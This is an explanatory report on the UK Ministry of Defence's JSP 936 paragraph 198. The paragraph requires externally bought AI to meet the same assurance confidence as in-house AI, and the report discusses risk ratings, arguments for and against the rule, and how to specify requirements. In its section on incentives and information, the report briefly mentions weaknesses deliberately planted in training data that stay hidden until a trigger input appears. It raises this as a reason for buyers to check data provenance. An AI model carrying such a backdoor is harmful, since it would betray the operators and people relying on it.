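# Holding bought-in military AI to in-house safety standards

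## What the requirement says and what it covers

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) holds the artificial intelligence (AI) it buys from outside to the same standard as AI built in-house or for the ministry under contract. This rule, which can be called assurance equivalence, is in paragraph 198 of *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the MOD's directive on AI. A Joint Service Publication, or JSP, is an internal rulebook for the armed forces and the civil servants who support them. The rule matters because armed forces now buy much of their AI from companies that designed it for other customers, and those companies hold most of the records of how they built it.

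Under paragraph 198, AI "acquired externally must attract the same level of confidence" that it meets the JSP's requirements as AI "developed within, or for, the MOD". The MOD warns that this can be harder than with traditional software, and that its teams may have to set up extra assurance capacity where evidence is insufficient. A second official statement of the rule came on 17 October 2025, when Luke Pollard, a defence minister, answered a parliamentary question about placing transparency, testing and accountability requirements on private defence contracts. He said external systems must "meet the same standards and give the same level of assurance" as systems "developed within the MOD" (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025).

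Pollard's rule and paragraph 198 differ slightly. Pollard said that both the standards and the assurance have to match, while paragraph 198 mentions only confidence, since the JSP's requirements already apply to everybody. "Assurance" is also more ambiguous, because it can mean either the work of checking or the confidence that the work produces. If Pollard meant the work, a bought-in product would need exactly the same checks as an in-house one. Under paragraph 198, a buyer who lacks the developer's test logs may reach the same confidence some other way, though this may take more work. Reading "assurance" as confidence fits the rest of the JSP better and is probably what Pollard intended.

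Pollard also left out the words "or for". Contractors build a lot of military equipment to MOD specifications. Paragraph 198 treats AI built this way as in-house, but under Pollard's wording it might count as external. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* uses a different boundary: its framework covers any AI that industry suppliers design and develop "at least in part". The JSP's wording governs MOD purchases, because a parliamentary answer describes policy and does not amend it. An in-house system is therefore one that the MOD develops or commissions, and a bought-in system is a product, model or component that its supplier did not develop to the MOD's specification.

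### Assurance, standards and tests

*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a Ministry of Defence (MOD) report on how its organisations are putting the policy into practice, defines assurance as gathering evidence and arranging it into a logical argument so that decision-makers know how much confidence to place in a system. The term still confuses people, and in December 2025 the MOD's panel of outside ethics advisers asked that any new policy document explain it, according to the *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025).

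Suppose the Army wants software that finds vehicles in drone video. A standard sets out what must be true, perhaps that the software finds nine vehicles in ten under stated conditions and that the developer kept its training images separate from the images it used for checking. A test is one observation, such as running the software on 2,000 images and counting the misses. Assurance is the argument for a conclusion about using the software, based on the tests and everything else known about it. That argument has to address whether the test images resemble what the drone will send back, whether the developer also used them for training, and what happens in fog or when the enemy drapes netting over a truck. A product can pass every test and still offer weak assurance if nobody on the buyer's side knows who chose the images or why.

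Those stated conditions are the system's operating domain, in which somebody has shown it to work acceptably (JSP 936 uses the engineering term "operational design domain"). The domain's limits may be places, times or functions. The MOD acknowledges that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its domain or guarantee it free of error inside. Bought-in products are awkward because the supplier first set those limits with some other customer in mind.

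The risk owner, the named official who accepts whatever risk remains when the system goes into use, then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Under JSP 936, confidence in a system must be in proportion to how much its users rely on it, and risk owners must judge the adequacy of the evidence throughout the system's life. The MOD expressly declined to provide a scale of dependability, so "the same level of confidence" means that the judgement about a bought-in system should agree with the one an official would have made about an in-house system for the same job. This is the weakest part of the rule, because two competent officials could disagree in good faith and the published text would not settle the matter. The confidence required does clearly depend on the use. A purchased personnel chatbot needs the same confidence as an in-house one, which is much less than a weapon needs.

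The risk owner is different from the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), whom each major MOD organisation appoints. RAISOs ensure that their organisation has the right processes and escalation routes. The MOD states that they do not act as developers, testers or certifiers. One of their duties does bear directly on purchases: where the UK uses AI developed abroad, the RAISO must be satisfied, usually through delegates, that it meets the UK's ethical policy. This duty appears in a passage about allies, but the wording covers any "non-UK developed AI". Cole and Wilkinson (2026) observe in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the UK relies on American technology and will continue to do so. The duty could therefore apply to a large share of what the MOD buys.

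### From need to acceptance

A defence purchase starts with a need, such as cutting the time Navy sailors spend sorting sonar recordings. JSP 936 applies as soon as AI looks like a possible answer, before anyone has picked a product. The project team must take legal advice and carry out an ethical risk assessment at the outset. If the team still wants AI, it writes requirements, which must describe the operating context. It must also analyse the hazards that AI would introduce, and it should write down how somebody will demonstrate that each requirement is met.

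At the contract stage, the MOD team must make the supplier show that it is competent to deliver a product in which users can have enough confidence for the job. Verification then checks that the system meets its requirements, and validation checks that it meets the user's needs. Acceptance also transfers risk, so when AI passes from a development team to an operational command, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. From then until disposal, users must monitor both the system's performance and its environment, in case either drifts outside the approved operating domain.

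The MOD or its contractor designs an in-house system, collects the data and trains it in the middle of this path, whereas the supplier of a finished product did all of that before the buyer was involved. JSP 936 devotes twenty paragraphs to those middle stages, from architecture to model development, and the buyer of a finished product can show compliance with most of them only through records the supplier happened to keep.

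Bought-in AI also comes in forms that fit the path more or less well:

- **A finished product**, such as a civilian robot that arrives with its own navigation software.
- **A cloud service**, which runs on the supplier's computers and which the supplier can alter.
- **A foundation model** (a large general-purpose AI model on which other products are built) inside a system that a contractor has assembled for the MOD.
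- **An open-source component**, such as a software library that anyone may download.

The last two blur the line between in-house and bought-in. A system built to an MOD specification counts as in-house under paragraph 198 even if the model that produces its answers came from a company that has never dealt with the MOD. In another paragraph of JSP 936, the MOD concedes that assuring commercial and open-source software "to the same degree as bespoke software" is a challenge, and it requires suppliers who use such software to give compelling arguments that confidence in the resulting AI has been maintained. The contractor therefore has to defend the whole system, but need not prove that the borrowed part was built like an in-house one. A further paragraph requires that, before an existing model is re-used, the risk owner has access to enough information about it, including its known errors,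 to understand the risk of using it.

A contract's label does not show whether paragraph 198 applies to it. In January 2026 Pollard told Parliament that the MOD had awarded two AI contracts since 5 July 2024, and that many more contracts not classified as AI would contain elements of it (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). A buyer who applied the paragraph only to contracts classified as AI would miss most of the contracts it covers.

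### What falls inside the policy

The MOD deliberately describes AI loosely, as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do so. Its diagram of typical techniques runs from linear regression and expert systems to large language models. In practice, scope depends on existing risk management, and in particular on whether the MOD developed or bought the item "to meet a specific Defence need". The requirement covers back-office software as well as weapons. The examples in JSP 936 include recognition software for surveillance, learning algorithms in command systems, decision aids for logistics and mission planning, and language models in personnel applications.

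Three examples of tools outside the requirement are openly available search engines, predictive text on commercial messaging services, and common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low". That condition applies only to the office tools and depends on the material produced, so the same Copilot licence may be exempt for a meeting note but in scope for a briefing that a commander will act on. A footnote makes users of exempt tools responsible for security and for checking output. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports the result of a freedom of information request: the MOD leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates, which is consistent with the footnote. However, a department that does not track where AI-written text ends up will struggle to know whether the low-risk condition was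 met. The JSP also requires documents made with AI to carry a statement that AI was used, but it is unclear whether this applies to text drafted in an exempt tool.

Some bodies apply the policy to such tools anyway. The SSRO, which regulates defence contracts awarded without competition, describes its use of Copilot as aligned with JSP 936. It limits the tool to information at the lowest classification, OFFICIAL, and has put it through a technical readiness review.

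New projects must implement the JSP from the start, while legacy AI that is still running or being repurposed should meet it as far as possible. Where it cannot, the team must go through a risk-assessed process of adaptation called tailoring. This leniency seems odd for repurposed systems, because a new purpose often means a new operating domain. Other paragraphs partly address this by requiring a fresh ethical risk assessment whenever material changes to a project's scope suggest that its risk profile has changed.

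Throughout JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, while "should" marks good practice that staff ought to consider and apply as far as they can. Paragraph 198 is a "must", as are testing across the operating domain and recording where training data came from. But stating performance requirements clearly is only a "should", as is contracting for access to data and algorithms through the product's life. If paragraph 198's "requirements" means only the compulsory ones, as the definition suggests, a buyer can satisfy the rule and still lack things that a careful in-house team would normally have.

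All these duties fall on MOD staff. Suppliers meet them through their contracts and need not copy the MOD's internal structure. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide, notes that the MOD does not expect industry partners to appoint a RAISO.

### Risk ratings and who approves

Every use of AI within scope must have an overall ethical risk rating, which combines the impact of a harm with its likelihood. The rating determines how senior the approval must be. In the table, the Second Permanent Under Secretary is one of the MOD's most senior civil servants, and a Top Level Budget organisation is a major branch of defence, such as the Army, that runs its own budget.

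| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical | Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Severe | Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-wide oversight, for example the central committees for requirements and investment |
| Moderate | Top Level Budget organisation, which may delegate |
| Minor | Top Level Budget organisation, which may delegate |

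A programme that costs too little to go to the central committees on financial grounds may still have to go to them, or to ministers, because of its ethical risk. This could well apply to an inexpensive off-the-shelf product. AI in kinetic effects (the use of physical force) and AI in novel or contentious applications get special attention, and the team must refer them to the MOD's AI policy unit where the risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. If severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risk is present, development or use must stop until the risk is under control.

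Two features of the scheme affect bought-in AI. First, it rates each use separately, so the same translation model might be rated as minor for canteen notices and far higher for intercepted messages. Second, approval depends on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". A supplier's safeguard can therefore lower the rating and allow a more junior person to approve the use. If the evidence for that safeguard is weak, the approver may be too junior, and the table would not show this.

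Outsiders cannot work out a rating because JSP 936 names the five levels but leaves the method for choosing between them to a second part. The first part is also not fully consistent, since one paragraph tells project leaders to inform their RAISO about "medium or high risk" AI, and neither term is one of the five levels.

### Which text is in force

The binding text is Part 1, the directive, in version 1.1 of November 2024. It is meant to be reviewed at least every two years. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that the MOD had already issued the policy internally by then, so by December 2026 two years have passed since both the internal and the public release. Version 1.1 nevertheless appears to be the latest public text. The Cove, an Australian Army site, cited it as the UK's position in an article written after September 2025. There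 may be a newer internal version, because the MOD does not put every JSP online, according to the Ministry of Defence's own list, *Joint Service Publication (JSP)*.

In October 2025 the MOD wrote that the policy would "be iterated", and that December officials and the ethics panel discussed refreshing the wider approach to responsible AI. The government has also changed, and Andy Burnham was prime minister by August 2026. Cole and Wilkinson want the new government to make testing mandatory. Testing is already mandatory inside the MOD for any AI within scope, but only under departmental policy, which the MOD can revise without asking Parliament.

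Part 2, the guidance, exists but is not public. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) shows that the MOD had finished its ethics risk toolkit by then. *Supporting Resources*, a page written with the MOD's science laboratory for teams that build military AI, lists that toolkit as Part 2 and directs readers to their MOD contact for a copy. A supplier without such a contact can use the AI Practitioner's Handbook, published in early 2026 by the Defence AI Centre (DAIC), the MOD's source of technical guidance on AI. The handbook offers templates, checklists and a map of the assurance process keyed to Part 1, though its legal and ethical content was unfinished when Whittaker described it.

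The MOD has also acknowledged that practice lags behind the directive. In its cover note to JSP 936, it calls the directive an "aiming point", says many of the supporting tools are still in development, and asks teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. A year later it described its implementation of responsible AI as at "a formative stage". Some in-house systems presumably fall short of the JSP too, and a supplier might ask to be held to what those systems achieve. Paragraph 198 gives little support for that request, because it demands confidence that a system meets the written requirements.

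## Why set the same bar, and the case against

A department that buys AI must decide how high to set its standard, meaning how well a system has to work and how sure officials have to be that it does. It must also decide whether to apply the same standard to systems built outside. In the case of the Army's vehicle-finding software, two people who disagree about whether finding nine vehicles in ten is good enough disagree about how high the standard should be. Someone who holds Army programmers to nine in ten but would accept eight from a company, or nine on weaker evidence, thinks the standard should depend on who built the system. Paragraph 198 deals only with whether the standard should depend on the builder. Most arguments against strict assurance are about how high the standard should be, so opposition to assurance equivalence looks larger than it is.

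### Harm and legal duty

The simplest argument for the rule is that the bar exists to limit harm, and the harm a system can do depends on what it does and where people use it. Who built the system should therefore make no difference to the bar. If the vehicle finder labels a school bus as an armoured car, the passengers are in the same danger whether a civil servant or a company in California wrote the code.

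This argument is convincing about the requirements themselves, but a system's origin can still be a clue to whether it meets them. The UK Ministry of Defence says in its cover note to JSP 936 that compliance depends on how a system does its job, and that choices at any point in its life can affect this. A buyer who knows that a company has sold forty similar products, and that the in-house team has never built one, can reasonably start out more confident in the company. Equivalence means that the risk owner ends up equally confident in both systems, even if they started out more confident in one.

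The legal argument starts from the duties that international law places on states that go to war. A state cannot hand those duties to a company by contract, and it cannot carry them out without knowing how its weapons behave. A state that buys a weapon therefore needs to know as much about it as a state that builds one. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identifies weapons review as the main such duty. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty applies in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of the weapon, so it covers buying and building alike. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states cannot simply accept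 a supplier's word on reliability, fairness or predictability, and that they need either their own experts or trusted outside evaluators.

Suppliers also have legal duties, but these differ from the MOD's. Under JSP 936, MOD teams take advice on the law that governs a system's development and use, while companies get their own advice on the law that governs how they develop the product. A company's lawyers may be satisfied that it had the right to train a model on certain photographs, but that does not establish whether an officer can lawfully use the model to pick targets.

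The legal argument covers less than paragraph 198 does. Article 36 binds only states that have joined the protocol, including the UK. The protocol does not define "new" or "weapons, means and methods of warfare", as Goussac and Boulanin point out, and many military uses of AI may fall outside it. A personnel chatbot is clearly not a weapon, but a translation tool whose output helps to choose targets is harder to classify. The MOD must obey privacy and employment law when it uses the chatbot, but doing so is not equivalent to a weapons review. Article 36 also does not specify how much evidence a reviewer needs, so a state could treat its own weapons and its purchases the same while reviewing both badly.

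### Incentives and information

Setting the same bar for bought and in-house systems removes an incentive to buy just to avoid scrutiny. Scrutiny takes time and money, and project managers are under pressure to deliver. In 2024, for example, the MOD adopted a procurement model that gives digital programmes three years at most. If purchases faced a lower bar, a manager who could either build or buy would have a reason to buy that had nothing to do with the product's quality. The temptation would be greatest for the riskiest systems, because those need the most scrutiny.

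The argument depends on a real choice between building and buying, which often doesn't exist. Powell and Oswald (2024) write in *AI Assurance for UK National Security* that national security bodies need industry's help to keep up with the best AI, because government is short of skills and money. The MOD is not going to build its own rival to the leading foundation models, so a lower bar for those models would not tempt anyone away from an in-house alternative. The worry is more realistic for a tool like the vehicle finder, which an Army team could plausibly write.

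An equal bar can also distort choices in the opposite direction. If it takes more work to show that a purchased system meets the bar, a manager may commission a worse system in-house because its paperwork will be easier. Applying the same standard to both does not remove this difference in work.

A separate argument is that the seller of a finished product knows what went into it and how it failed during development, while the buyer usually does not. The seller also profits if the buyer thinks well of the product, so it would give much the same praise whether the product was good or bad. The buyer should therefore give that praise little weight until somebody has checked it. Powell and Oswald found that suppliers can be reluctant to talk openly about performance figures and intellectual property. They also warn that when a buyer does receive documents, the review can become a rubber stamp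 unless the reviewers are capable and diligent.

In-house developers want their work to look good as well. JSP 936 allows for this by having a separate team check the model on data set aside for that purpose. The difference is that the MOD can tell its own developers to open their files.

Phil Morris, then head of defence AI at Palantir's British business, proposed a way for the MOD to test models without requiring manufacturers to disclose their source code or the models' numerical weights. His evidence is in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024), the transcript of a House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee hearing with defence and technology companies. He wanted the MOD to run competing models through thousands of scenarios and millions of pieces of data. It could then discover, for instance, that a model works well in one setting but fails over desert when the drone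 is at a certain height.

This would remove much of the seller's advantage in knowing how well the system performs. It would do less about a weakness planted deliberately in the training data, which may stay hidden until a particular input triggers it. That is one reason the MOD also wants to know where the data came from. The seller's greater knowledge is therefore a reason for buyers to examine purchases more closely to reach the same confidence, but not to demand a better product from a company than from an in-house team.

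### What allies need to know

British forces seldom expect to fight alone, and a British sensor may one day guide an ally's missile. The ally cannot inspect every company behind the sensor, so it has to rely on British standards. If those standards exempted purchases, they would give the ally little assurance, because the UK buys so much of its AI. The MOD says more generally in the cover note that responsible AI processes increase assurance between NATO allies. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), the report that followed the hearing, also favours shared standards and practices with allies "where appropriate".

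This is the weakest argument for equivalence. A country can hold its purchases and its own systems to the same standard while its neighbour uses a different standard for both. According to Goussac and Boulanin, states are changing their procurement processes independently and without a common vocabulary, and it is unclear how well their separate frameworks agree with shared principles. An ally might also trust a product because of its own tests, whatever the British rule is. Sharing test results with allies would probably reassure them more than paragraph 198 can.

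### The cost of waiting

The companies' case against heavy assurance is mostly about time. Richard Drake of Anduril, an American defence technology company, told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that businesses like his issue a software update every two weeks, but that the MOD is better set up for an older style of buying. Morris wanted the MOD to worry less about commercial and financial risk and more about "the potential of operational failure of not deploying AI". He said a country in what he called a pre-war state no longer had time to spare.

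Both men had products to sell, and Morris admitted that his view was what people might expect from a software company. But the House of Commons Defence Committee heard similar views from people outside the industry. Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, said that British defence tries to avoid regret over purchases that go wrong, and ought to recognise that wasting time through excessive caution also reduces its military capability. James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe accepted that there were good reasons for caution, including safety, but thought that reluctance to try new things could gradually reduce the UK's military advantage.

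The war in Ukraine strengthens this case. Goussac and Boulanin describe how Russian jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots, and how Ukraine has responded with drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own. Such an advantage can disappear within months as the enemy adapts, so after a year of careful assurance, the jammer a drone was designed to counter might no longer be in use. Ukrainian units can buy directly from an online marketplace of more than a thousand products, and the country's digital ministry does not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence. Even so, products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review before they reach the marketplace, although few details of the review are public.

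Delay can lead to deaths, and officials should take that into account when they decide how much evidence to wait for. But soldiers would need a better drone just as urgently if Army programmers had built it. Urgency is therefore a reason to accept more risk in an emergency with both in-house and bought-in systems, and the MOD leaves some room for this. Under JSP 936, risk owners may face considerable uncertainty when conditions are changing fast, but they must understand that uncertainty and explain the risks to everyone involved in operating the system.

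The parliamentary evidence also has limits. The companies spoke in February 2024, months before the MOD published JSP 936, so they were not criticising paragraph 198. The inquiry deliberately took no evidence on how to use AI safely, reliably and accountably, because a House of Lords committee had just reported on those questions. So although the House of Commons Defence Committee complained that JSP 936 contains little mention of pace, it was in no position to judge whether the safeguards were excessive. Morris imagined the MOD choosing among in-house models, third-party models and models from allies, and comparing each with its competitors, but he did not ask for easier treatment for outsiders.

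Rapid change is a slightly different problem. If a product changes every fortnight, test results from March may no longer describe it in April. It is also unclear which updates would need a fresh legal review, because Article 36 does not define "new". The same 2024 procurement model made "spiral development" the MOD's default, which means fielding a basic version early and improving it in use. In-house software should therefore change quickly too, but the MOD decides when those changes happen.

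Goussac and Boulanin argue that states need not choose between speed and care. Early conversations with suppliers, for example, could help a military work out whether it needs AI for a job. This may be optimistic, since they acknowledge that neither the United States nor the UK has resolved the tension, and that close collaboration could let industry shape what the military asks for.

### Who sets the threshold

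In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute fear that safety standards are already falling. They focus on the risk threshold, the level below which people may accept a risk and above which somebody must act. In older safety-critical industries, they argue, engineers estimated the risks and public institutions decided how much was tolerable. Engineers then wrote a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system was acceptably safe for a specific use.

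The thresholds could be precise. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also use safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail when needed, from between 1% and 10% of the time at the lowest level to no more than 0.01% at the highest.

Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping this tradition's vocabulary while changing what the words mean. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, mentions a robustness target based on a safety case. Khlaaf and West call this backwards, because a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target. Other company frameworks aim to show that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as a catastrophe or how unlikely it must be.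 Companies also test their models for harmful outputs in general, although a system can only be safe or unsafe in a particular use. A military official who receives a document called a safety case may assume the term has its usual defence meaning, and approve a system that only appears safe.

They blame the supposed AI arms race with China for making this acceptable, and reject the idea that lower thresholds would increase military strength. They argue that commercial and military models are not properly separated, so weaknesses in the commercial supply chain could give adversaries a way into military systems. If they are right, some of the capability that companies say the armed forces have lost through caution would have been a liability.

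The MOD disagrees with Khlaaf and West about whether average human performance can be a measure of acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West rule it out because AI fails in ways that are different from human failures and hard to predict. Under JSP 936, a team may be able to argue that AI is acceptable because it is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. The example is route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when humans planned the routes. The MOD's comparison is reasonable, since somebody has to plan the routes and human planners make mistakes. But different planners make different mistakes, while one model might send every convoy over the same weak bridge. An average can hide this risk, so the comparison is fair only if it includes failures that happen together.

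SIPRI's report suggests another reply, that insisting on the old thresholds might in practice mean doing without the AI. Established ways of proving hardware reliable are difficult to apply to machine learning, so Goussac and Boulanin see a dilemma between waiting until AI can meet existing standards and looking for new measures that suit it. Khlaaf and West would presumably accept going without AI for the most dangerous uses. The MOD agrees in principle, because JSP 936 forbids adopting AI where the difficulties of assurance present too much risk.

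Khlaaf and West's criticism of missing numbers also applies to the MOD, since JSP 936 has no scale of dependability, so holding a purchased model to the MOD's bar would not give them the fixed public thresholds they want. Their doubts about what AI can do date from April 2025 and are less convincing now that models have improved. The argument about who should set the threshold still holds, because improving a model does not determine how many deaths are tolerable. They agree with the MOD that a model's origin should not change the standard it must meet, and write that defence systems must comply with established assurance frameworks and that foundation models are "no exception".

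### Objections that do turn on origin

A commercial product may have millions of users before the MOD looks at it, and they will have found faults that no military trial would reach. A new in-house system has no such history. Andrew van der Lem of Faculty, a British AI company, told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that innovation in AI was coming from the consumer sector and that defence could learn a great deal from healthcare and retail. He was asking the MOD to open up to new suppliers, but his argument could easily be extended to treat civil use as evidence that a product works.

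A record of civil use is evidence that a buyer should consider, and MOD policy already favours civil standards where they apply. Its value depends on how closely the civil use resembles the military use, and the resemblance can be slight. Khlaaf and West cite findings that foundation models perform poorly in languages other than English, especially Arabic, and reports that Israeli forces nevertheless used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza. Satisfaction among English-speaking office workers is almost no evidence that a model is fit for that use. Customers also complain mainly about the errors they notice, and a fluent mistranslation may go unnoticed for months. Civil use can count towards the required confidence, sometimes heavily, but it does not justify requiring less.

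The more serious objection is that a rule written for bespoke development may shut out the best product. The House of Commons Defence Committee found that the MOD tends to specify technical requirements in too much detail too early, which discourages suppliers from finding creative solutions. Drake complained of customers who specify things "down to the paint colour", and of the industry that exists to prove they got what they specified. Powell and Oswald add that if assurance costs too much at the outset, start-ups with limited resources will be left behind.

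Paragraph 198 seems to avoid this problem by asking for equal confidence rather than identical checks. But several requirements in JSP 936 describe how developers must work. They must produce separate data for training, testing and verification, and justify every software framework or library they use to develop algorithms. Somebody must also have recorded the origin of the data from the moment of collection. A company that built an excellent product three years ago without doing these things cannot do them retrospectively. Read literally, the rule could favour a mediocre in-house system with complete records over a much better one from outside.

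This is the best argument against assurance equivalence as the MOD has written it. Tailoring the requirements can address it, but a team can tailor a requirement sensibly only if it knows what the requirement is for. For example, developers keep test images separate from training images so that a model cannot score well by memorising them. A buyer can get much the same protection by testing the finished product on images the supplier has never seen.

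## Turning "the same standard" into a testable requirement

"The same standard" can mean the same confidence, the same development process, the same list of requirements, or performance at least as good as that of whatever the product replaces. Testing a finished product on new images can replace the separate data sets that an in-house team would have kept if the buyer wants the same confidence, but no later test can substitute for the same development process. A supplier can meet the standard in one sense and fail it in another, so the buyer has to choose a meaning before signing a contract.

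### Four meanings of "the same"

Suppose the Army decides not to write its own vehicle detector for its reconnaissance drones and considers a commercial one instead. Its maker sells it to traffic planners for counting cars in aerial photographs.

The Army could give the company the same list of requirements it would have given its own programmers. The company would then have to show that its product meets them all. This is easy to write into a contract, but an in-house team may leave things off its list because it can settle them in conversation. Army programmers who share a corridor with the drone crews might never write down which cameras the software has to work with, so a company could meet every written requirement and still deliver something the crews cannot use. The list also sets no standard of proof, so a company could claim that its detector finds nine vehicles in ten after trying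 it on twenty photographs.

Asking for the same development process is more demanding. The company would have to show that it took the steps an in-house team takes, such as reviewing its code and having separate people check the model. *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a Ministry of Defence (MOD) code of practice for munitions, gives a good reason to ask for this when it warns against assuming that testing alone will find every bug. Testers can find faults that appear with the inputs they try, but most programs are too complex for them to try every combination. The MOD therefore considers a rigorous development process the only viable way to limit the danger from bugs in munitions software, and it expects more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

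That reasoning fits code that people write line by line. A trained detector gets most of its behaviour from its data, and no reviewer can read its numerical weights and find where it confuses ambulances with army trucks. Knowing that the developers followed a good process is therefore probably less informative for a detector than for missile fuze software. A detector built for traffic planning may also fail over a forest, even if the company followed every step perfectly.

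If the Army asks for the same confidence in a stated claim, the evidence can come from any source, including the company's records and the Army's own trials. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for the US Defense Department in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Developers must use an assurance case, which is a safety case widened to cover effectiveness, to show that a system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope without unacceptable risks. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no acceptable level of performance or risk, so two buyers could follow their process and apply different standards. A claim also becomes easier to prove as its scope shrinks. The company might prove that its detector works on sharp summer photographs of car parks without showing that it works in the winter conditions in which the Army flies.

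The remaining option is to compare the product with whatever it replaces, in this case analysts who watch the video. The company's detector would have to do at least as well as the analysts on the same footage. This works only if somebody has measured how well the analysts do, and it provides no standard when the system does a job that nobody did before.

Paragraph 198 combines two of these meanings, because it demands the same confidence that a product meets the same requirements. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 makes some development steps compulsory, but it does not require a single development process or recommend one sequence of stages over another. Comparison with the old system is optional. Where AI replaces or supplements an existing approach, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, paragraph 77 says it "may be appropriate"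 to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE).

JSP 936 does not define "globally". The word presumably means "overall", so AI could do worse than the old approach in one respect if it did better in others. Say the analysts find 85 vehicles in 100 and mistake one ambulance in 2,000 for a military vehicle. A detector that finds 95 in 100 but makes that mistake with one ambulance in 500 might count as better overall, though it would put four times as many ambulances in danger.

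Paragraph 208, the source of the route-planning example, is about risk, not performance targets. Its wording does not specify whether the risk is a rate or a total. Software can process a hundred times as much video as a team of analysts, so at the same error rate it would mislabel a hundred times as many ambulances. Neither paragraph compares bought-in systems with in-house ones. Equivalence requires only that if the MOD lets one builder argue from the old system's record, it must let the other do so too.

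### Writing the specification

A buyer can turn a general need into a testable requirement in six steps. The entries below for the vehicle detector are invented, and the MOD has published no figures of this kind.

| Step | Entry for the vehicle detector |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Points out vehicles in drone video to an analyst, who checks each label before anyone acts on it |
| Operating domain | The Army's own drone cameras, in daylight, in all seasons, over farmland, forest and towns, with some vehicles under netting |
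| Hazards | An analyst accepts a label that calls an ambulance military; a convoy drives into vehicles that the detector missed |
| Performance limits | Detects at least 90 percent of vehicles across the operating domain; labels a protected vehicle, such as an ambulance, as military in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases |
| Required confidence | 95 percent for both limits |
| Form of proof | Results on footage the supplier has never seen, set out in an assurance case |

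The intended use has to come first because the other entries depend on it. Kapusta and colleagues want developers to record foreseeable misuse as well. For example, a unit short of analysts might start passing the detector's labels straight to its artillery, and the specification should either rule this out or set limits strict enough for that use.

A civil product is most likely to fall short on its operating domain. The military delta is the difference between the conditions the product was designed for and those of military use, including hostile action. JSP 936 requires anyone who buys a civil robot or autonomous system containing AI to identify this difference and test for drops in performance. The same reasoning applies to a drone-mounted detector built for traffic planners, who never needed it to detect objects under camouflage netting or withstand attempts to fool it. The MOD team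 must also demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when conditions fall outside the domain. In thick fog, for instance, the detector might stop labelling and warn the analyst.

At this step, the requirements must describe the spread of conditions in both the training data and the test data, which is awkward for buyers. An in-house team can decide that a fifth of its training images will show snow, but the traffic company chose its images long ago. The Army can specify the test data, but it can only ask what was in the training data and then judge whether the two are close enough.

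The hazards should determine the performance limits. If the drones film 200 protected vehicles a week, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means that the detector will misclassify one as military about every five weeks. If the analysts catch nine in ten of these mistakes, about one a year will get past them. They may do worse than that, because a blurred picture that the software misclassifies is also hard for a person to identify. This sort of calculation is allowed under JSP 936, which lets a team tolerate some wrong outputs if the whole system's outcome is acceptable. Somebody still has to decide whether one such mistake a year is tolerable.

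The wording of the limits matters as much as the numbers. A drone that circles an ambulance for a minute records about 1,500 frames at 25 frames a second. If every frame counted as a case, the detector could label the ambulance as military in one frame and stay within the limit. A case should therefore mean one encounter with one vehicle, and mislabelling the vehicle as military in even one frame should count as an error.

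To test performance "across the operating domain", the Army should require 90 percent in each main condition separately. Otherwise, a detector that finds 95 percent of vehicles on open ground and half of those in woods will score 90.5 percent if nine-tenths of the test vehicles are on open ground. Even with separate requirements, a detector that found every vehicle but never called any of them military would satisfy both limits and be useless to anyone looking for enemy trucks. The Army would therefore also need a minimum rate for recognising military vehicles and a limit on false alarms.

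JSP 936 only recommends stating performance requirements alongside functional ones, but paragraph 76 requires the team to define performance targets for the operating context and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. A buyer who leaves the numbers out therefore breaches the directive, whatever the supplier has promised.

The 95 percent figure means that a detector with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test no more than 5 percent of the time. Showing this takes thousands of encounters. The figure accounts for chance in the choice of test cases, but not for footage that looks nothing like the real battlefield or a supplier who has already trained on the test images. A statistical result is therefore only one part of the "level of confidence" in paragraph 198, which is the risk owner's broader judgement.

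Engineers normally trace each requirement through the design to the code that implements it. The MOD admits in JSP 936 that with machine learning this is often impossible at the most detailed level. The team must instead show that the training method and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. An in-house detector would have the same gap in traceability, so the Army should not mark down a purchased one for it, but with a purchased detector the Army lacks the knowledge of the data that an in-house team would have.

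### What the Defence Standards add

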